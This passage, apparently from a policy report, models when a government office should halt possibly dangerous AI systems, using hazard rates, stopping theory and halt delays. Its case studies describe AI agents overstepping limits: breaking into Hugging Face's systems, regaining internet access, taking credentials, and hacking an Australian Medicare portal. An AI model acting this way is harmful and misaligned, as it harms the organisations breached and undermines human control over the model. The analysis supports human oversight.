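All three offices begin with the same suspicion, face the same losses and receive evidence of the same quality, yet one should act when the probability of danger reaches 1.5 percent, while another should wait until it is much higher. Demanding "strong evidence" regardless of the hazard would be right in the first row and badly wrong in the third. The probabilities in the second column are also the shares of halts that are justified. When λ is 0.1, for example, 100 of 10,000 cases involve dangerous systems, and the office halts 70 of them in time. It also halts about 1,170 of the 9,900 safe systems, so about 5.7 percent of its halts are justified.

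In the third row, the office does better by waiting than by halting at once, even though it loses more than half of the dangerous cases. As in the example with a single wait, waiting loses little because the office starts at only 1 percent. It loses about 0.0055 in missed halts and saves about 0.0069 in false ones. An office that started at 2 percent would already be above the threshold in this row and should halt immediately. In the other two rows, it should still wait.

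A fast hazard can also make dangerous systems look safer the longer they stay under control. While dangerous systems remain under control, the logarithm of the odds grows by an average of I − λ a year, which is negative when λ is 1 and I is 0.5. If the office doesn't see alarming evidence early, it will probably never halt. In about a third of dangerous cases, the odds would never reach the threshold even if control lasted forever.

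The threshold and the two chances of halting depend on I and λ only through their ratio, so halving the hazard λ has the same effect on them as doubling the evidence rate I. An office that learns ten times as fast and loses control ten times as fast gets the same results in a tenth of the time. In the earlier list of channels, removing the risk from released or stolen weights lowered λ from 0.10 to 0.06 a year. That change would raise the share of dangerous systems halted in time from 70 to 77 percent and lower the share of safe systems halted from 12 to 8 percent. To get the same improvement from better audits, the office would have to raise I from 0.5 to 0.83.

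When evidence is poor, the office should therefore halt on less of it. If models learn to hide their faults and I drops permanently from 0.5 to 0.1, with λ still at 0.1, the threshold falls from 5.7 to 2.0 percent. It falls because it depends on how much the office can still expect to learn, which in this case is little. Many people would say that unreliable tests should make the office slower to halt. Such tests do make each alarming result less convincing, but the office already accounts for that when it updates the odds with Bayes's rule.

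The threshold depends on the losses as much as on the speeds. With λ at 0.1 and I at 0.5, the threshold odds are six times the break-even odds, whatever B/C is. The threshold probability is then 24 percent with Jones's middle estimate of B/C, 19, and 76 percent with his estimate of 1.9. People who agree about the evidence and the hazard could therefore still disagree about whether to halt, because they estimate B/C differently.

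The office also has to watch the evidence continuously, or nearly so. A fixed review date wastes observations, as in Wald's problem, and gives dangerous systems time to escape. With λ at 0.1, the best single review date is about three and a half years away. At that review the office would halt 55 percent of dangerous systems in time and 13 percent of safe ones. The rule in the table halts 70 percent of dangerous systems in time and 12 percent of safe ones, and its overall value is about 40 percent higher.

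### No hazard, a very fast hazard and no learning

As λ approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit. The office should wait until it is practically certain that a system is dangerous before halting it, since it will still catch every dangerous system and hardly ever halt a safe one. Similarly, Alfonsi and Jourdain find that when the interest rate is zero, the holder of a put can do no better than wait forever.

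This conclusion requires three conditions besides a hazard of zero. First, dangerous systems must do no harm while the office still controls them; otherwise waiting does harm even when control is secure. Second, evidence must keep arriving, because if the rate of evidence falls, the odds may never reach a high threshold. Third, the office must not discount the future. With a discount rate of 3 percent, no hazard and I at 0.5, the hiring formula gives a threshold of 16 percent.

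The solution also requires evidence to be free. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* (2015) studies the classical test, in which every unit of observing time has the same cost, whatever the odds. For the office, waiting is harmful only if the systems are dangerous. With λ at 0.1, a year of waiting loses about 0.001 × B when the probability of danger is 1 percent and about 0.05 × B when it is 50 percent, so at low odds the office can keep watching and lose almost nothing. If audits had a running cost, the office would need a second, lower threshold at which to stop paying for them. Ekström and Wang also solve a testing problem with two thresholds, and they do not expect an explicit formula for them.

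With a very fast hazard, the threshold falls to the break-even odds, C/B, but not below them. Urgency can remove the reason to wait, but it cannot justify a halt at odds where never halting would be better. An official who argues that the office must act because the window is closing still has to show that the odds exceed C/B, as long as B and C are right and the halt is permanent.

In the example, the office should halt at once if λ is above about 50 a year, meaning the average window is shorter than about a week. Because it does not wait, its chance of halting a dangerous system in time is 100 percent, higher than in any row of the table, but it also halts every safe system.

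If I stays at zero because the office never learns anything, the threshold is again C/B. If the office's tests are useless today but it expects a good way to read a model's internal signals next year, it has a reason to wait that the formula does not include.

The evidence rate may also depend on the odds, since an office will probably order more audits when it is more worried. Alfonsi and Jourdain prove that a put still has a single best exercise price when the share's volatility varies with its price between two positive limits, and show that higher volatility lowers that exercise price. So if I varies with the odds between 0.25 and 1 a year, and λ is 0.1, the office's threshold lies between 3.4 and 9.9 percent. The result doesn't cover an evidence rate that falls over time as models improve.

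Incidents can also make the odds jump. One flag from the stronger test multiplies the odds by eight, which can carry them from well below the threshold to well above it. Option theorists often find the best exercise price by "smooth pasting", the condition that the value of waiting and the value of acting meet with the same slope. *Some remarks on first passage of Levy processes, the American put* (2005) reports that various authors have found that a single threshold is best for several kinds of prices that jump, but it warns against assuming that smooth pasting holds. So the office can probably keep a rule with one threshold, although the formula will no longer give the exact threshold.

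A distant final date for the decision should matter little. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* shows that, in the classical test, the best stopping time approaches the one for unlimited time as the horizon grows. A hazard that changes from year to year is a more serious problem for the formula, because two offices with the same odds may then have very different amounts of time left.

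## How the shape of the hazard changes the moment to act

If the hazard changes over time, the halting threshold generally changes too. Two offices may agree about the losses, the tests and the total chance of losing control, yet one may need to halt today while the other should continue, because they expect to lose control at different times.

### Two tests and three kinds of loss

Suppose the office can run one test a year for two years and may halt after either test. As in the earlier example with a single wait, the probability of danger is 2 percent, C/B is 1/100, and the test flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If the systems are dangerous, a halt ordered today is certain to work, and one ordered after two years works half the time. The cases below differ only in when this chance of success falls. All values are in units of B.

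| When the loss happens | S after one year | S after two years | Halt now | Best plan that waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the second year | 1 | 0.50 | 0.0102 | 0.0157 |
| At a constant rate | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.0102 | 0.0111 |
| All in the first year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0102 | 0.0077 |

The office should wait in the first two cases and halt at once in the third. It therefore cannot decide based only on a forecast that it has a 50% chance of still being able to halt in two years.

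In all three cases, the office's best waiting plan is to halt if the first test flags the systems, and otherwise to test again and halt if the second test flags them. Most of the plan's value comes from halts after the first test, so the chance that control survives the first year matters most. Waiting beats halting now if that chance is above 0.65, compared with 0.70 when there was only one test. The difference is small because a second test helps only when the first has missed a dangerous system.

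### Backward induction, step by step

The office can find the best plan by starting at the last date and working back to today, a method called backward induction. These are the steps for the middle row of the table.

1. List the dates on which the office can decide, and write down S for each: 1 today, 0.71 after a year and 0.50 after two.
2. List every record of results the office could have on the last date. For each, calculate the probability that the systems are dangerous and produce it, and the probability that they are safe and produce it. For two flags these are 0.0128 and 0.0098. For one flag and one clean result, in a given order, they are 0.0032 and 0.0882. For two clean results they are 0.0008 and 0.7938.
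3. For each record, multiply the probability for dangerous systems by S, and subtract the probability for safe systems times C/B. This gives the value of a halt on the last date: 0.0063 after two flags, 0.0007 after one and −0.0075 after none. The office halts if the value is positive. If it is negative, the office leaves the systems running and counts the record as zero.
4. Go back one date. For each record there, add up the values of the records that can follow it, which gives the value of waiting. Compare this with halting on that date and keep the larger. After one flag, halting is worth 0.0103 and waiting 0.0070, so the office halts. After a clean result, halting loses 0.0060 and waiting is worth 0.0007, so it waits.
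5. Repeat step 4 until today. Before rounding, the two values just kept add up to 0.0111, the value of waiting today. Halting now is worth 0.0102, so the office waits.

When a problem has more dates, there are too many possible test records to list, but the office only needs to track the probability of danger. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (2007), solved problems with 60 dates by calculating the value at each date for 1,000 evenly spaced probabilities. The office can use the same method for tests that become less accurate as models improve by entering different error rates for each year.

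If there is no natural last date, the office can choose a distant one. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* (2016) studies a tester in a similar position to the office, who may raise an alarm early but may declare that all is well only after the last sample. In its numerical examples, the thresholds stay nearly constant until the last ten samples, so moving a distant end date further away would hardly affect today's decision.

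### Uncertain deadlines and falling thresholds

Frazier and Yu wanted to explain how people and animals decide under time pressure. In their model, an observer watches noisy signals and must say which of two sources produced them before a deadline whose timing is uncertain. The observer is penalised slightly for each moment of delay, and also for a wrong answer or a missed deadline. Frazier and Yu proved that, for a large class of deadlines, the observer should never require stronger evidence as time passes. The upper and lower thresholds for choosing a source either stay where they are or move towards each other, and with a fixed deadline they meet just before it.

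The class consists of deadlines for which, as long as the deadline hasn't come, the chance that it will come within the next week never falls. It includes fixed dates, deadlines with a constant hazard, and deadlines with a normal or uniform distribution. It also includes those with the bell-shaped gamma distributions that the paper simulates.

The main idea of the proof also applies to the office. Suppose the office would wait next year at certain odds. If it has the same odds this year, it can follow next year's plan twelve months early. When the hazard never falls, the office is at least as likely to keep control at each step as it would be a year later. Waiting is therefore at least as good this year as next year, so this year's threshold must be at least as high.

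The theorem has two exceptions. If missing the deadline is less harmful than guessing, the observer may prefer to run out of time, and the thresholds can then move apart. The other exception is a deadline that is likely to come either soon or much later. Once the early period has passed, the observer has plenty of time and can require stronger evidence. A government is in this position if a court case this spring might end its power to halt AI, but it otherwise expects to keep that power for years.

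In this model, the deadline does not depend on which answer is right. In the office's problem it does, because only dangerous systems can escape, so the theorem does not apply directly.

### A deadline that depends on the hidden state

The hiring problem analysed by Campbell and colleagues covers this case, because good candidates may disappear faster than bad ones. Their model allows these rates to change over time, and in general the best threshold can then move in complicated ways. But they give a condition under which it falls, at least after an adjustment: neither the rate at which good candidates disappear nor the gap between that rate and the rate for bad candidates may ever decrease. In the office's problem, dangerous systems take the place of good candidates and safe systems never escape, so the rate and the gap both equal the hazard λ, and the condition is simply that λ never decreases.

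When the condition holds, the product of the threshold odds and the ratio of the two survival chances falls. For the office, that ratio is S(t). The threshold itself can still rise, as it does in several of the paper's examples.

The paper solves six examples numerically, each with a final date. In three, good candidates disappear at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time and bad ones at a constant rate of 0.4. The threshold rises for most of the period and drops steeply near the end. In a fourth, the harm from a bad hire triples over the period, much as C would grow if the economy came to depend on AI. The threshold follows roughly the same path.

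In the fifth example, the threshold never rises. At first, good candidates disappear only slightly faster than bad ones, at rates of 0.50 and 0.49, so a candidate's continued availability is almost no evidence of quality. In the sixth example, which has sudden losses, the threshold rises sharply when the chance that a good candidate is still available drops sharply, and it falls when the expected penalty for a bad hire drops.

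In the constant-rate examples, raising the gain from a good hire from 1 to 5, while the loss from a bad one stays at 1, doesn't always lower the threshold, which shows how easy these problems are to misjudge. In this model the gain also determines how clearly the candidate's ability shows in the interview, so the change raises the evidence rate ninefold and makes further observation more useful.

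### One rule on two scales

Rising and falling thresholds seem to conflict because the odds can be measured in two ways, which Ekström and Wang keep separate. The office can use test evidence alone, or it can also account for continued control by multiplying the odds by S(t).

In the constant-hazard example, C/B is 0.01, the evidence rate is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.1 a year. If the office counts continued control as evidence, it should halt when the probability of danger reaches 5.7 percent, whether that happens today or in ten years. If it counts only its test results, the threshold is 5.7 percent today, 9.0 percent after five years and 14 percent after ten. Both rules lead to a halt on the same day. The test-only threshold rises because a later order is less likely to work against dangerous systems.

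An office that publishes its threshold should therefore say which odds it means. A critic who saw the threshold move from 5.7 to 14 percent might wrongly accuse the office of changing its rule. The more serious mistake would be to mix the scales, for example by applying a fixed threshold of 5.7 percent to test evidence for ten years. The office would then halt too readily in later years, when many of its orders would come too late to help.

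### Five hazards over five years

The next table shows the results of backward induction for the five hazard shapes from the earlier section, all of which leave a 60 percent chance that a halt still works after five years. The office runs the stronger test once a year and makes its last decision after the fifth test. C/B is still 1/100. Each entry is the probability of danger at which the office should halt, taking continued control into account.

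| Shape of the hazard | Today | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, halves every year | 3.1% | 5.3% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Constant | 6.0% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Unknown date within five years | 6.9% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Rising, doubles every year | 20% | 12% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Known date, just after the fourth test | wait | wait | wait | wait | 1.7% | 1.0% |

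All the rows end at the break-even probability of about 1 percent because the office has no more tests to wait for. In the three middle rows, the hazard never falls during the five years, and the threshold falls throughout, in line with the theorem. With a falling hazard, the threshold more than triples in three years, then falls because the last date is approaching.

An office that puts danger at 5 percent today should halt immediately if the hazard is falling, and wait for at least one test in every other case. At 2 percent it should wait whatever the shape, but its best plan is worth more when losses come later, because the office can learn more before they occur. That plan is worth 0.0189 with a known date, 0.0176 with a rising hazard, 0.0161 with an unknown date, 0.0158 with a constant hazard and 0.0133 with a falling one.

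The constant row also shows the pattern from the hiring examples. On test evidence alone, its threshold rises from 6.0 to 6.4, 6.7 and 7.0 percent across the first four columns, then falls to 4.7 and 1.6 percent.

These thresholds depend on how often the office tests. For a constant hazard, the formula from the last section gives about 13 percent, more than double the 6.0 percent in the table. The gap arises mostly because the formula assumes that evidence arrives continuously. An office with one test a year has to risk a tenth of its remaining control before it learns anything. If it could spread the same evidence over many small audits, it could be more patient.

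### A known date

If the hazard is zero until a known date, the office loses nothing by waiting until just before that date, because a halt would work just as well then and the office will have seen more results. It can halt earlier without loss only if the evidence is already so strong that the remaining tests could not change its decision.

*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* proves a similar result for a tester who must keep the false alarm rate below a fixed limit and wants to raise a justified alarm by a deadline. The test that maximises the chance of doing so has the same power as an ordinary test with a fixed sample size. If the observations follow a normal distribution, the best test never raises the alarm early, because the remaining observations could always outweigh the evidence so far, however strong. If each observation is a yes or a no, the best test can raise the alarm early,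 but only close to the deadline.

The paper also considers rewards that shrink at a constant rate, which corresponds to a constant hazard. Such rewards favour earlier alarms, so the tester has to take larger risks and may miss cases that a patient tester would catch. The paper derives a simple betting rule for this problem. In the office's terms, the rule is certain to raise a justified alarm eventually only if the evidence rate is at least as high as the hazard.

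What the office should do on the last safe day depends on what happens afterwards. If the date will close the recovery window for certain, it should use the break-even odds, because this is its last useful decision. Suppose instead that a company will publish a model's weights on that day, and that publication closes the window with a probability q of 40 percent. If the hazard is zero afterwards and evidence keeps arriving, the office could let the date pass, wait until it is practically certain, and still stop 60 percent of dangerous systems with almost no false halts. A halt before publication is better only if

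odds × q × B > C.

The halting threshold just before the date is therefore (C/B)/q. That is 2.5 times the break-even odds, or a probability of 2.4 percent. The threshold in the table is lower, at 1.7 percent, because the office there has only one more test after publication and so gives up less by halting.

Officials like known dates because a date spares them a difficult judgement about when to act. But a company can publish early, and a theft can happen at any time. Suppose the office in the table starts at 2 percent, trusts the date and decides after four tests, but the hazard was constant all along. Its plan is worth 0.0124, about a fifth less than the best plan for a constant hazard. This is still better than halting today, so the mistake is tolerable with these numbers. It would be worse at higher odds of danger, where each year of lost control matters more.

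### An unknown date

An event is harder to plan for when the office cannot predict its date. If the event is equally likely at every moment in the next five years and has a 40 percent chance of closing the window, the hazard starts at 0.08 a year and rises to 0.13, because fewer possible dates remain as time passes. The thresholds in the table are therefore close to those for a constant hazard, but slightly higher at the start and lower at the end.

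The lag between closed and open models suggests a danger more concentrated in time. If a comparable open model is equally likely to appear at any moment between four and eight months from now, the hazard is zero for the first four months, then jumps to 0.10 a month and climbs to 0.17 by the eighth. The office can use the first four months as it would the time before a known date. After that, it should expect its threshold to drop.

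It may have to lower its threshold even sooner if it is less sure about the four months. Frazier and Yu compared deadlines with the same average date but different amounts of uncertainty, and found that the thresholds converged earlier when the deadline was more uncertain, because the observer had to guard against an early end from the beginning. If the hazard is constant, the threshold doesn't move. Dayanik and Yu (2013), in *Reward-Rate Maximization in Sequential Identification under a Stochastic Deadline*, show that this remains true when the observer chooses among more than two hypotheses.

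The office may be able to see the event when it happens. Seeing a complete loss of control would not change the best rule, but seeing a rival's release would, because the release leaves a 60 percent chance that a halt still works and removes the reason to hurry. The office should therefore raise its threshold as soon as it sees the release, provided it expects no further losses. If it misses the announcement, it will keep acting as if the danger were still ahead.

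Advance notice would help more. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* analyses a tester whose samples may run out at any time, but who learns which sample is the last and can still decide after seeing it. The best rule uses a constant running threshold while more samples may come, and a terminal threshold, which depends only on the prior odds and the losses, once the last one has arrived. The office could do the same if companies had to give notice before publishing weights. It would not need to halt before receiving notice, and would then compare halting immediately with what it could still achieve after publication.

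In the five-year example, guaranteed notice raises the value of the best plan only from 0.0161 to 0.0166. The notice may arrive in the first year, before the office has any test results, and the office then has to decide with almost no evidence. More early testing would make the notice more useful.

### A rising hazard

The rising hazard in the table grows from about 0.01 a year to 0.37, and the falling hazard follows the same path in reverse. An office with a rising hazard loses less than 2 percent of its ability to halt in the first year, so at the start it should wait if the probability of danger is below 20 percent. Three years later, it should halt at 4.1 percent.

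Suppose the office puts danger at 10 percent today and waits, but technical problems prevent the next two tests from producing a usable result. Because control has not been lost, the office lowers its estimate slightly, to 9.6 percent. By then the threshold for halting has fallen to 6.8 percent, so the office should halt even though it has found no new sign of danger. Officials who have promised to act only on new evidence would find this hard to defend. They would do better to announce at the start that the threshold will fall, and explain why.

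When the hazard is rising, putting today's hazard into the constant-hazard formula would also be a mistake, because it would imply that the office has decades when most of the losses are only a few years away. The result is an upper limit on the threshold, and with a hazard near 0.01 a year this limit may be far too high to be useful.

The direction in which the threshold moves depends on the assumption that dangerous systems do no harm while the office still controls them. *Opportunistic Detection Rules* instead applies a penalty to each further sample taken when an alarm is justified, which is like assuming that dangerous systems do some damage every month. Depending on how this penalty compares with the penalty for errors, the thresholds in its examples rise towards the deadline, fall towards it, or briefly overshoot. They rise when delay matters most, because a low threshold at the start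 lets the tester raise the alarm early and prevent later damage. If models already do serious harm before they can escape, an office may need to start with a lower threshold than the table suggests, even if its hazard is rising.

### A falling hazard

When the hazard is falling, an office that is going to halt should do so at the start. Most of the loss comes in the first year, so the office in the table should halt today if it puts danger at 3.1 percent. If it waits a year and still puts danger at 5 percent, it should no longer halt, because much of the loss it could have prevented has already happened and waiting has become safer.

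A simple limit shows how quickly its demands should grow. Let ℓ be the chance, if the systems are dangerous and the office still has control, that it will ever lose control from now on. By waiting until it is practically certain, the office can stop a share 1 − ℓ of dangerous systems and hardly any safe ones. It should therefore never halt unless

odds × ℓ > C/B.

For this hazard, ℓ is 0.41 today, 0.23 after one year and 0.06 after three. The office should not halt below these limits: 2.4 percent today, 4.1 percent after one year, 14 percent after three and 38 percent after five. In later years, the table's thresholds are lower than these limits because the office in the table has to make a final decision after the fifth test. Without that deadline, the threshold would keep rising.

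The limit applies only if good evidence keeps arriving, so an office whose tests are getting worse should halt on weaker evidence than the limit implies. The limit also depends on the office being right that the hazard is falling. A laboratory that wants to avoid a halt has an incentive to say its security is improving fast, since this supports a higher threshold next year. That claim supports a higher threshold today only if the hazard has already fallen. If the hazard is high now and will fall soon, this year is the most dangerous time to wait.

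Some officials may prefer a single fixed threshold that they never have to recalculate. Research on a simpler stopping problem gives some idea of when this is reasonable. *IID Prophet Inequality with Random Horizon* (Giambartolomei, Mallmann-Trenn and Saona, 2024) considers a gambler who sees a series of random prizes and must take or reject each one immediately, without knowing when the series will end. It compares the gambler with a prophet who knows every prize and the final date. If the hazard of the series ending never falls, a gambler with one well-chosen fixed threshold can expect at least half of what the prophet gets.

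This guarantee also holds for a wider class of endings, in which the hazard may sometimes dip. But no fixed threshold can guarantee any constant share of the prophet's winnings across the opposite class, which includes all falling hazards. Some of the hardest cases need a rule that changes over time. For one family of these cases, an effective rule is to reject an initial group of prizes and then take the first one that beats all earlier prizes.

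This doesn't settle the question for falling hazards, because the class also contains other endings. Giambartolomei and colleagues only conjecture that the guarantee of one half also fails when the hazard falls throughout. Their gambler also knows what each prize is worth, whereas the office has to learn whether a halt is justified. The result is still a reason to trust a fixed threshold less when the hazard is falling than when it is constant or rising. In the table, an office that kept today's 3.1 percent threshold for three years would by then halt at less than a third of the probability it should require.

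## Allowing for the delay between a warning and an effective halt

In the models so far, an order takes effect as soon as the office gives it. In practice, somebody has to notice the warning, officials have to decide how to respond, and engineers have to switch the systems off. The halt delay, d, covers only the last step, from the order until it takes effect, but dangerous systems can escape during any of the three. Two incidents from 2026 give some idea of how long each step can take. Neither involved a halt at scale, so an office that has to stop many companies' systems would probably need longer.

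### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion by an autonomous AI system "earlier this week". Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

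At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about odd activity inside the company's network, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the test runs responsible. They connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later, when they contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI believed it had shut down work with the whole model family by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

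By then the attack had been over for more than two weeks. Hugging Face had ended it within two days of detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI's halt came too late to limit this attack, though it may have prevented further ones.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Its responders traced an alert on 27 June to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, they discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. The report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI took five and a half hours to decide if the delay is counted from the alert of 19 July, or 22 days if it is counted from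 the alert of 27 June.

### The Medicare portal

The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirms the unauthorised access and apologises for its response. Most of the dates come from government emails and messages released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order.

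OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security team saw the message about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

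Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more facts before it spoke to those affected. He now thinks "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The office faces the same dilemma on a larger scale. OpenAI waited for better evidence and treated the wait as harmless, even though an email is far easier to take back than a halt.

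| Period | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 8 days, from the break-in to OpenAI's alert | Up to 54 days, from the breach to OpenAI's internal record |
| Deciding | 5.5 hours, or 22 days from the June alert | 34 days, 29 of them before OpenAI told the government |
| Carrying out | Up to 10 days, until the last version was off | Less than a day |

The last entry is short because the agency only had to switch off its own website. The noticing times are probably too short as a guide to future incidents, because they come only from breaches that somebody noticed. Kwon agreed that the Australian breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Searching old records for such cases was also costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day.

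### A fixed closing date

Suppose the recovery window will close for certain at a known time T. An order then has to go out by

T − d

to have any effect. At that last useful moment, the office should apply the break-even odds. After that, it should not halt at all. The order could no longer stop dangerous systems, but it would still cause the loss C if the systems were safe.

The office therefore can't use evidence that arrives near the end of the window. Suppose the office starts with a 2 percent probability of danger, with C/B at 1/100, and runs the stronger test from the earlier examples once a year. The window closes just after the fourth test. If an order works at once, the office can use all four results, and its best plan is worth 0.0189 (in units of B, as before). If the order takes six months to carry out, the office has to decide after three results, and its best plan is worth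 0.0176. A one-month delay reduces the value by the same amount, because the fourth result still arrives too late. But with a one-month delay, the office can avoid the whole loss by running the fourth test a few weeks earlier.

### A constant hazard

When the hazard is constant, an order given today stops dangerous systems only if control lasts for another d years, which has a probability of e^(−λd). The office can therefore replace B by B × e^(−λd) in the earlier formula. C stays the same, because a false halt does as much harm after a delay as without one. This gives

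halting threshold = (C/B) × e^(λd) × (1 + I/λ).

When the hazard is constant, the delay raises the threshold of evidence for ordering a halt, because it makes every halt less useful. Ordering early does not avoid an unusually dangerous period, since the next six months are no more dangerous than any other six. If the danger is about to increase, however, an office that is slow to carry out a halt should order one on weaker evidence.

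The next table uses the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of constant hazards: C/B is 0.01, the probability of danger starts at 1 percent, and the evidence rate is 0.5 a year.

| Hazard a year | Halt delay | Probability of danger at which to halt | Dangerous systems halted in time | Safe systems halted | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 5.7% | 70% | 12% | 0.0058 |
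| 0.1 | 1 month | 5.7% | 69% | 12% | 0.0058 |
| 0.1 | 6 months | 5.9% | 66% | 11% | 0.0055 |
| 1 | None | 1.5% | 45% | 31% | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 1 month | 1.6% | 35% | 24% | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 6 months | 2.4% | 10% | 7% | 0.0003 |

Even a six-month delay hardly matters at a hazard of 0.1 a year, but at a hazard of 1 a year it removes almost four-fifths of the plan's value. This is partly because fewer orders to halt succeed and partly because the office rightly gives fewer of them.

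If officials consider no new evidence in the meantime, time spent noticing and deciding lowers the values in the last three columns as much as time spent carrying out the order. If they keep learning while they decide, some of that time is ordinary waiting and may be worth it. In the Medicare incident, 88 days passed between the breach and the closure of the portal. A delay that long would reduce the remaining chance to halt dangerous systems by 2.4 percent if the hazard is 0.1 a year, and by 21 percent if it is 1 a year.

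These figures are too optimistic if the warning is a sign that an escape has begun. The agents in the Hugging Face case regained access to the internet on 8 July and were inside another company's systems three days later. If the hazard jumps to 0.1 a day after such a warning, a delay of eight days leaves only a 45 percent chance that the halt still works. An office that knows only its average yearly hazard would badly underestimate how much an eight-day delay lowers that chance.

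### A rising hazard

If the hazard changes over time, the office should use its value at t + d rather than at t. Waiting one more day moves the effective halt from day t + d to day t + d + 1, so the wait adds the chance of losing control during that extra day.

The break-even rule changes in the same way. For odds based on test results alone, it becomes

odds × S(t + d) × B > C.

The table below repeats the calculation for a hazard that doubles every year, but adds a delay. The office again runs one strong test a year for five years, and the hazard keeps doubling until the last order takes effect.

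| Halt delay | Today | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 month | 19% | 11% | 6.5% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 6 months | 16% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

With a six-month delay, the office faces a hazard 41 percent higher than today's, so for most of the period it should halt on weaker evidence. An office that puts the probability of danger at 18 percent today should wait if its orders take effect immediately, but halt if they take six months. The delay raises the threshold only in the last column, where the office has no further tests to wait for and the delay's only effect is to lower the chance that the order will work.

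### Orders that the office can cancel

These formulas assume that the office cannot cancel a halt order. If it can, it should order the halt earlier, because it can use the time before the halt takes effect to learn more and decide whether to cancel.

Suppose the probability of danger is 2 percent, the result of the stronger test is due in six months, and a halt takes six months to carry out. The office could give a final order now. It could wait for the result and give the order only after a flag, so that the halt would take effect a year from now. Or it could start the halting process now and cancel it if the result is clean.

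| Hazard a year | Final order now | Wait, then order on a flag | Start now, cancel on a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0092 | 0.0135 | 0.0142 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0049 | 0.0087 |

The last column leaves out the cost of preparations that may prove unnecessary. Starting early is worthwhile if this cost is below about 7 percent of C at a hazard of 0.1, or about 38 percent at a hazard of 1. Warning operators, moving hospitals to backup software and preparing the legal papers might well cost less than that, though nobody has published an estimate.

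With a hazard of 0.1 and preparation costs of 5 percent of C, the office should start a cancellable halt once the probability of danger exceeds 1.3 percent. It should give a final order without waiting for the test only if the probability exceeds 3.8 percent. A rule with a single threshold for both decisions would get one of them wrong.

The advantage shrinks if the preparations make escape more likely, for example by prompting someone to copy the weights before the order takes effect. It also depends on officials being willing to cancel the order after a clean result. If they would never cancel it, the higher threshold applies.

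### When further monitoring recovers nothing

*Optimal Stoppage of Doomed Processes* (2026), a preprint from August that has not been through peer review, studies delay in a related problem. A project runs to a planned end and uses up resources throughout. It may be doomed, and the evidence of this builds up gradually. If a decision to stop at time s takes effect after a lag d, the time it recovers is

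t_end − d − s,

or zero if this is negative. During the final stretch of length d, which the preprint calls the dead zone, monitoring recovers nothing, however clear the evidence has become. The same is true of the office's last d years before a fixed closing date. The office is worse off in one respect, since a late order can still shut down safe systems.

The preprint's main example is a 36-month trial of a drug that does not work, with a lag of two months. It compares continuous monitoring with a single look at the data. Both plans are set to have the same chance, about 9 percent, of stopping the trial if the drug is as effective as hoped. Continuous monitoring saves 55 percent of the failing trial's duration. A single look saves 43 percent at the best time, which is 30 percent of the way through, and 37 percent at the usual time, the midpoint. A later look is more likely to reveal failure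 but leaves less of the trial to save.

A longer lag reduces all these savings without changing the comparison much. When the lag grows from two weeks to six months, the saving from continuous monitoring falls from 59 to 46 percent, and the saving from the best single look falls from 46 to 36 percent. For the most effective drugs, the midpoint look stops slightly fewer trials that would have succeeded than continuous monitoring does, so the abstract is not quite right that continuous monitoring stops fewer at every effect size examined.

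The two-month lag is a judgement made in the preprint, and the percentages do not apply to AI, because stopping a failing trial halfway saves half of it, whereas the office's halt either comes in time or does not. Continuous watching also beat the best single review in the earlier comparison at a constant hazard, which is the closest equivalent to the office's situation.

The preprint also assumes the lag is known, which an office would be unwise to do. Suppose a halt takes one month to carry out in four cases out of five and six months in the fifth, an average of two months. An order given two months before a fixed closing date then fails one time in five. The office should plan for the whole range of delays and rehearse halts to find out what causes the long ones.

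### Hurricane evacuation

Officials who evacuate coastal cities face this problem. Forecasts of a hurricane's path become more accurate as the storm approaches, but a large city may need two or three days to empty. Officials have to give the order while the forecast is still poor, or risk having people on the roads when the storm arrives.

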